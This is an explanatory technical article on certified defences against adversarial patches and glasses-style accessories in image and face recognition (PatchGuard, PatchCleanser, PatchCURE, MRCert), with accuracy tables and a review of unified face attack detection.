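In ResNet-50, the receptive field of each local feature is wider than the picture, so a small patch can influence every feature. PatchGuard therefore uses BagNet-17, a version of ResNet-50 with many of its 3 by 3 filters replaced by 1 by 1 filters. Each local feature then depends on only 17 by 17 pixels. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the network produces a grid of 26 by 26 features, with receptive fields centred 8 pixels apart.

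If an accessory is $p$ pixels wide, the receptive field $r$ pixels wide and the spacing $s$ pixels, the accessory can affect at most

$$w=\left\lceil\frac{p+r-1}{s}\right\rceil$$

features in that direction, where the brackets mean rounding up. A square of 32 by 32 pixels, or 2% of the picture, gives (32 + 17 − 1)/8 = 6. Wherever the attacker puts it, it can affect at most 36 of the 676 features.

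Those 36 could still dominate the result if the network added everything up. For each class, PatchGuard therefore sets negative values to zero, finds the 6 by 6 window with the most evidence for that class, and removes it. The class with the most remaining evidence wins.

This puts the attacker in a bind. For a wrong class, call the evidence outside the attacked window $t$ and the evidence inside it $e$. The attacker controls only $e$. The removed window contains at least as much evidence as any other, so the defence removes at least $e$, and what remains is at most

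$$t+e-e=t$$

A stronger pattern gains nothing, because the defence removes the window it falls in or one with even more evidence.

The attacker can also erase evidence for the right class, but only inside the attacked window and only down to zero. Suppose the right class has 100 units of evidence and the attacker erases 15. The defence then removes the strongest remaining window, worth another 20. This leaves the right class with 65, so the attack must fail if no wrong class has more than 40 units outside the attacked window. If the attack must fail at every position of the window, the picture is certified, meaning that no square pattern of that size can make the defended classifier get it wrong.

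### What the proof costs

| Classifier | 10 kinds of object: ordinary accuracy | 10 kinds: certified | 1,000 kinds: ordinary accuracy | 1,000 kinds: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no defence | 99.6% | none | 76.1% | none |
| PatchGuard, 1% of pixels | 95.2% | 89.0% | 55.1% | 32.3% |
| PatchGuard, 2% of pixels | 95.0% | 86.7% | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| PatchGuard, 3% of pixels | 94.8% | 83.0% | 54.1% | 19.7% |

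The proof lowers ordinary accuracy by fewer than five points with ten kinds of object, and by more than 20 with a thousand. Most of the larger loss comes from the small receptive fields, since BagNet-17 without any masking reaches only 56.5%. Telling thousands of similar faces apart would be hard for a network that never combines an eye with a mouth before adding up the evidence.

Small filters can produce many isolated local scores in one pass, so computation is not the obstacle. PatchGuard took 16.6 milliseconds per picture on a graphics card, against 11.8 for ResNet-50. Xiang and colleagues also built a version that cuts the picture into overlapping strips and classifies each one separately, which took 404.4 milliseconds. Deb and Jain's grid of scores roughly matches the small-filter approach, but without a proof.

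Xie and colleagues' patch detectors have no guarantee like PatchGuard's, even though an accessory can affect only the patches it touches. PatchGuard can discard the attacked features because the rest of the picture still shows the object. An attack detector has to find the accessory itself, so it needs the patches that contain it. If the attacker makes all of those patches look harmless, the others show only ordinary face, so isolating the patches can't guarantee detection.

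The accessory's shape also matters, although Xiang and colleagues found little difference between solid rectangles of about the same area. With ten kinds of object, they certified 79.4% of pictures for a square of 48 by 48 pixels and 78.0% for a strip of 16 by 144 pixels. But the defender must estimate the shape in advance, and glasses are not a solid rectangle. The example glasses contain 3,248 attacked pixels, spread over a box of 160 by 50 pixels. A window that covers the box must remove 22 by 9 features, or 29% of the grid. A square sticker with the same number of attacked pixels would need a window of only 10 by 10 features, or 15%.

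Xiang and colleagues suggest that a defence can handle several separate patches either by treating them as one large region, as in this calculation, or by removing the strongest features wherever they are, which certifies fewer pictures. For a square patch of 96 by 96 pixels, slightly larger in area than the box around the glasses, PatchGuard certified 50.7% of pictures in a test with ten kinds of object. A face recogniser would probably do worse, because the box around the glasses covers both eyes.

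### Refusing a picture with a guarantee

Certified detection only raises an alert and does not try to recover the right answer. This is closer to what a detector in front of a face recogniser does. *PatchCensor* (2021) describes the common method, which hides each possible patch location in turn and compares the resulting predictions.

PatchGuard++, a later design by Xiang and colleagues, saves computation by extracting the image's local features only once. It then removes each possible window of features in turn and predicts again. If removing any window changes the prediction, and the new prediction is confident enough, the system raises an alert.

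One of the windows must contain all the features that the attacker can reach. Removing that window leaves the same features as removing it from the unattacked image. If the prediction from those remaining features is correct and confident enough, any attack that changes the overall prediction will make the two predictions disagree and trigger the alert.

Under this rule, a face recogniser would accept a match only if it holds under every mask. An impersonator's match depends on the glasses, so it should disappear when the mask covers them. But covering the eyes can also break a genuine match. Xiang and colleagues' experiments with ten kinds of object give an idea of how often this might happen. BagNet-17 misclassified 4.1% of ordinary pictures, but at least one position of a 6 by 6 window gave a wrong answer for 7.3%. The difference, about three percentage points, is a rough estimate of the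 false alarms a strict rule would add. Requiring more confidence before an alert reduces false alarms, but also the number of pictures with a guarantee.

### PatchCleanser and the glasses no mask fits

*PatchCleanser* (2021) covers parts of the image itself, so it works with any classifier and doesn't lose accuracy by relying on small receptive fields.

The masks must be placed so that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is. According to *PatchCURE* (2023), if the patch is $p$ pixels wide and neighbouring masks start $s$ pixels apart, each mask must be at least $p+s-1$ pixels wide. A 32-pixel patch and a spacing of 33 pixels therefore require masks 64 pixels wide, and six positions in each direction cover a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. The system then needs 36 passes for an ordinary picture, four times as many as Xie and colleagues' nine patches. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) calls the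 patch size and the number of masks "security parameters", and explains that the first depends on the threat and the second on the computing budget.

If all the masked copies produce the same answer, the system returns it. If one copy produces a different answer, the system adds a second mask to that copy, trying every position, and accepts the different answer only if it stays the same under every second mask. If the first mask hid the patch, the second masks cover only ordinary parts of the picture, so the answer should stay the same. If the first mask missed the patch, one of the second masks will cover it, and the wrong answer should change. The proof applies to any picture that the classifier labels correctly under every pair of masks.

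In the RADAP experiments, PatchCleanser did poorly on faces. These are the accuracies that Liu and colleagues report for dodging attacks:

| Attack | PatchCleanser | RADAP with grid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.70% | 94.01% |
| Sticker | 63.21% | 91.28% |
| Glasses | 5.18% | 84.72% |
| Respirator mask | 0.44% | 83.55% |

The proof covers only patches that fit under one mask, so the 5.18% doesn't contradict it. The example glasses are 160 pixels wide, so a mask of 64 by 64 pixels would leave most of the frame visible wherever it was placed. Even two such masks would not cover the frame. The visible part can still mislead the recogniser, which may then give every masked copy the same wrong name, and the system accepts that name.

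A mask large enough to cover the glasses would solve this in theory, but it would hide both eyes, and often other large parts of the face as the system moved it across the image. Few faces would then pass the test that the proof requires. The accessory's size also matters, as well as its outline. PatchCleanser did even worse against a respirator, which is compact but covers much of the lower face. Liu and colleagues likewise conclude that PatchCleanser handles small patches well but struggles with large or intricate ones.

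### Better proofs, same squares

Certified defences for everyday objects have improved a great deal since PatchGuard. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that PatchCURE reached an ordinary accuracy of 81.4% on a thousand kinds of object and certified 53.4% of pictures against a 32-pixel square. PatchGuard had an ordinary accuracy of 54.6% and certified 26.0% of pictures against a patch of about that size. Part of the gain comes from using a transformer, which is a stronger underlying network, but the large loss of ordinary accuracy no longer looks inevitable.

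The certificates described so far apply to ordinary test photos, whose correct answers the researchers know. Zhou and colleagues address real use, where an operator has only the camera's picture, which may already contain an attack. Earlier masking defences could never certify a successfully attacked picture, because they require every masked copy to give the same answer as the unmasked picture, and the mask that covers the patch changes the answer.

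MRCert uses up to four masks together and applies different tests depending on whether the picture seems to contain no patch, one or two. Zhou and colleagues attacked photos from the thousand-class collection with 16-pixel squares, which cover only 0.5% of the picture. MRCert returned the right answer with a certificate for 35.1% of the successful attacks, while PatchCURE did so for none. MRCert's rate against 32-pixel squares was 24.8%. These rates would be far too low for an access system that refused everything without a certificate.

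Running the certification on all 50,000 photos in the collection's validation set took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per photo. That might be acceptable at a border gate but not for unlocking a phone.

The proofs still assume a contiguous square, so they fit a small sticker on a hat much better than a pair of glasses. Treating the two rims as two patches doesn't help yet. Each rim of the example glasses measures 70 by 50 pixels, and Zhou and colleagues report that neither PatchCURE nor a competing method could certify any picture against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels or larger.

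### Transformers that share information between tiles

A transformer also starts by dividing the image into tiles. With a common tile size of 16 by 16 pixels, a 224 by 224 face image becomes 196 tiles. Each layer then uses attention to update every tile's features with information from the others, so the features of a cheek tile can reflect the glasses above it. The transformer keeps context that separate patches lose, but without their isolation, a small accessory can influence every tile.

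Researchers have recently used large pretrained networks, many of them transformers, to detect both physical and digital face attacks with one model. *DINO-VPT* (2026) adapts such a network by visual prompt tuning, which trains a small set of extra inputs instead of the whole network. *Spoofing-aware Prompt Learning for Unified Physical-Digital Facial Attack Detection* (2025) builds on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. It learns separate prompts for physical and digital attacks because a shared prompt makes the signs of each less distinct. In *UniShield*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 52,025 questions and answers derived from a graph that links kinds of attack to their visual signs, and they report high accuracy.

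Adversarial accessories fall between the field's two categories of attack, physical and digital. *Unified Physical-Digital Attack Detection Challenge* (2024) describes physical attacks as prints, masks and screen replays, and *Spoofing-aware Prompt Learning* lists the same three as typical. The challenge paper groups adversarial attacks with deepfakes as digital attacks, which change the picture before it reaches the verification system. *Unified Face Attack Detection with Micro Disturbance and a Two Stage* (2024) reports that UniAttackData, the dataset used in the challenge, also counts adversarial attacks as digital. A detector can therefore do well on both the physical and digital parts of such a benchmark without showing that it can catch a printed pattern on someone's face.

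Benchmark scores are even weaker evidence of how a detector will perform against informed attackers. UniAttackData is a fixed collection of pictures, so its attackers can't have adapted to a detector trained later. Basic's results showed that a detector can do almost perfectly on such attacks and still fail against informed ones.

The training methods may carry over to accessories better than the scores. The winning entry in the 2024 challenge added simulated signs of physical and digital attacks to its training pictures (*UniAttackData Unified Physical Digital Attack Detection Challenge*, 2025) and generalised well to unseen attack types. Adding simulated accessories would be a natural extension. The third-placed entry, described in *Micro Disturbance*, gained ten points by training on very subtle anomalies. This seems less useful against bright printed glasses but might help with low-contrast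 patches.

Evidence on whether transformers resist adversarial patches is mixed, and none of it comes from attack detectors. *PatchCensor* cites research that found transformers more vulnerable to physical patches than other networks. In the RADAP experiments, however, with JPEG compression as the only defence, a transformer recogniser still matched 91.0% of same-person pairs under attacks with glasses, while four convolutional recognisers matched between 6.6% and 49.1%.
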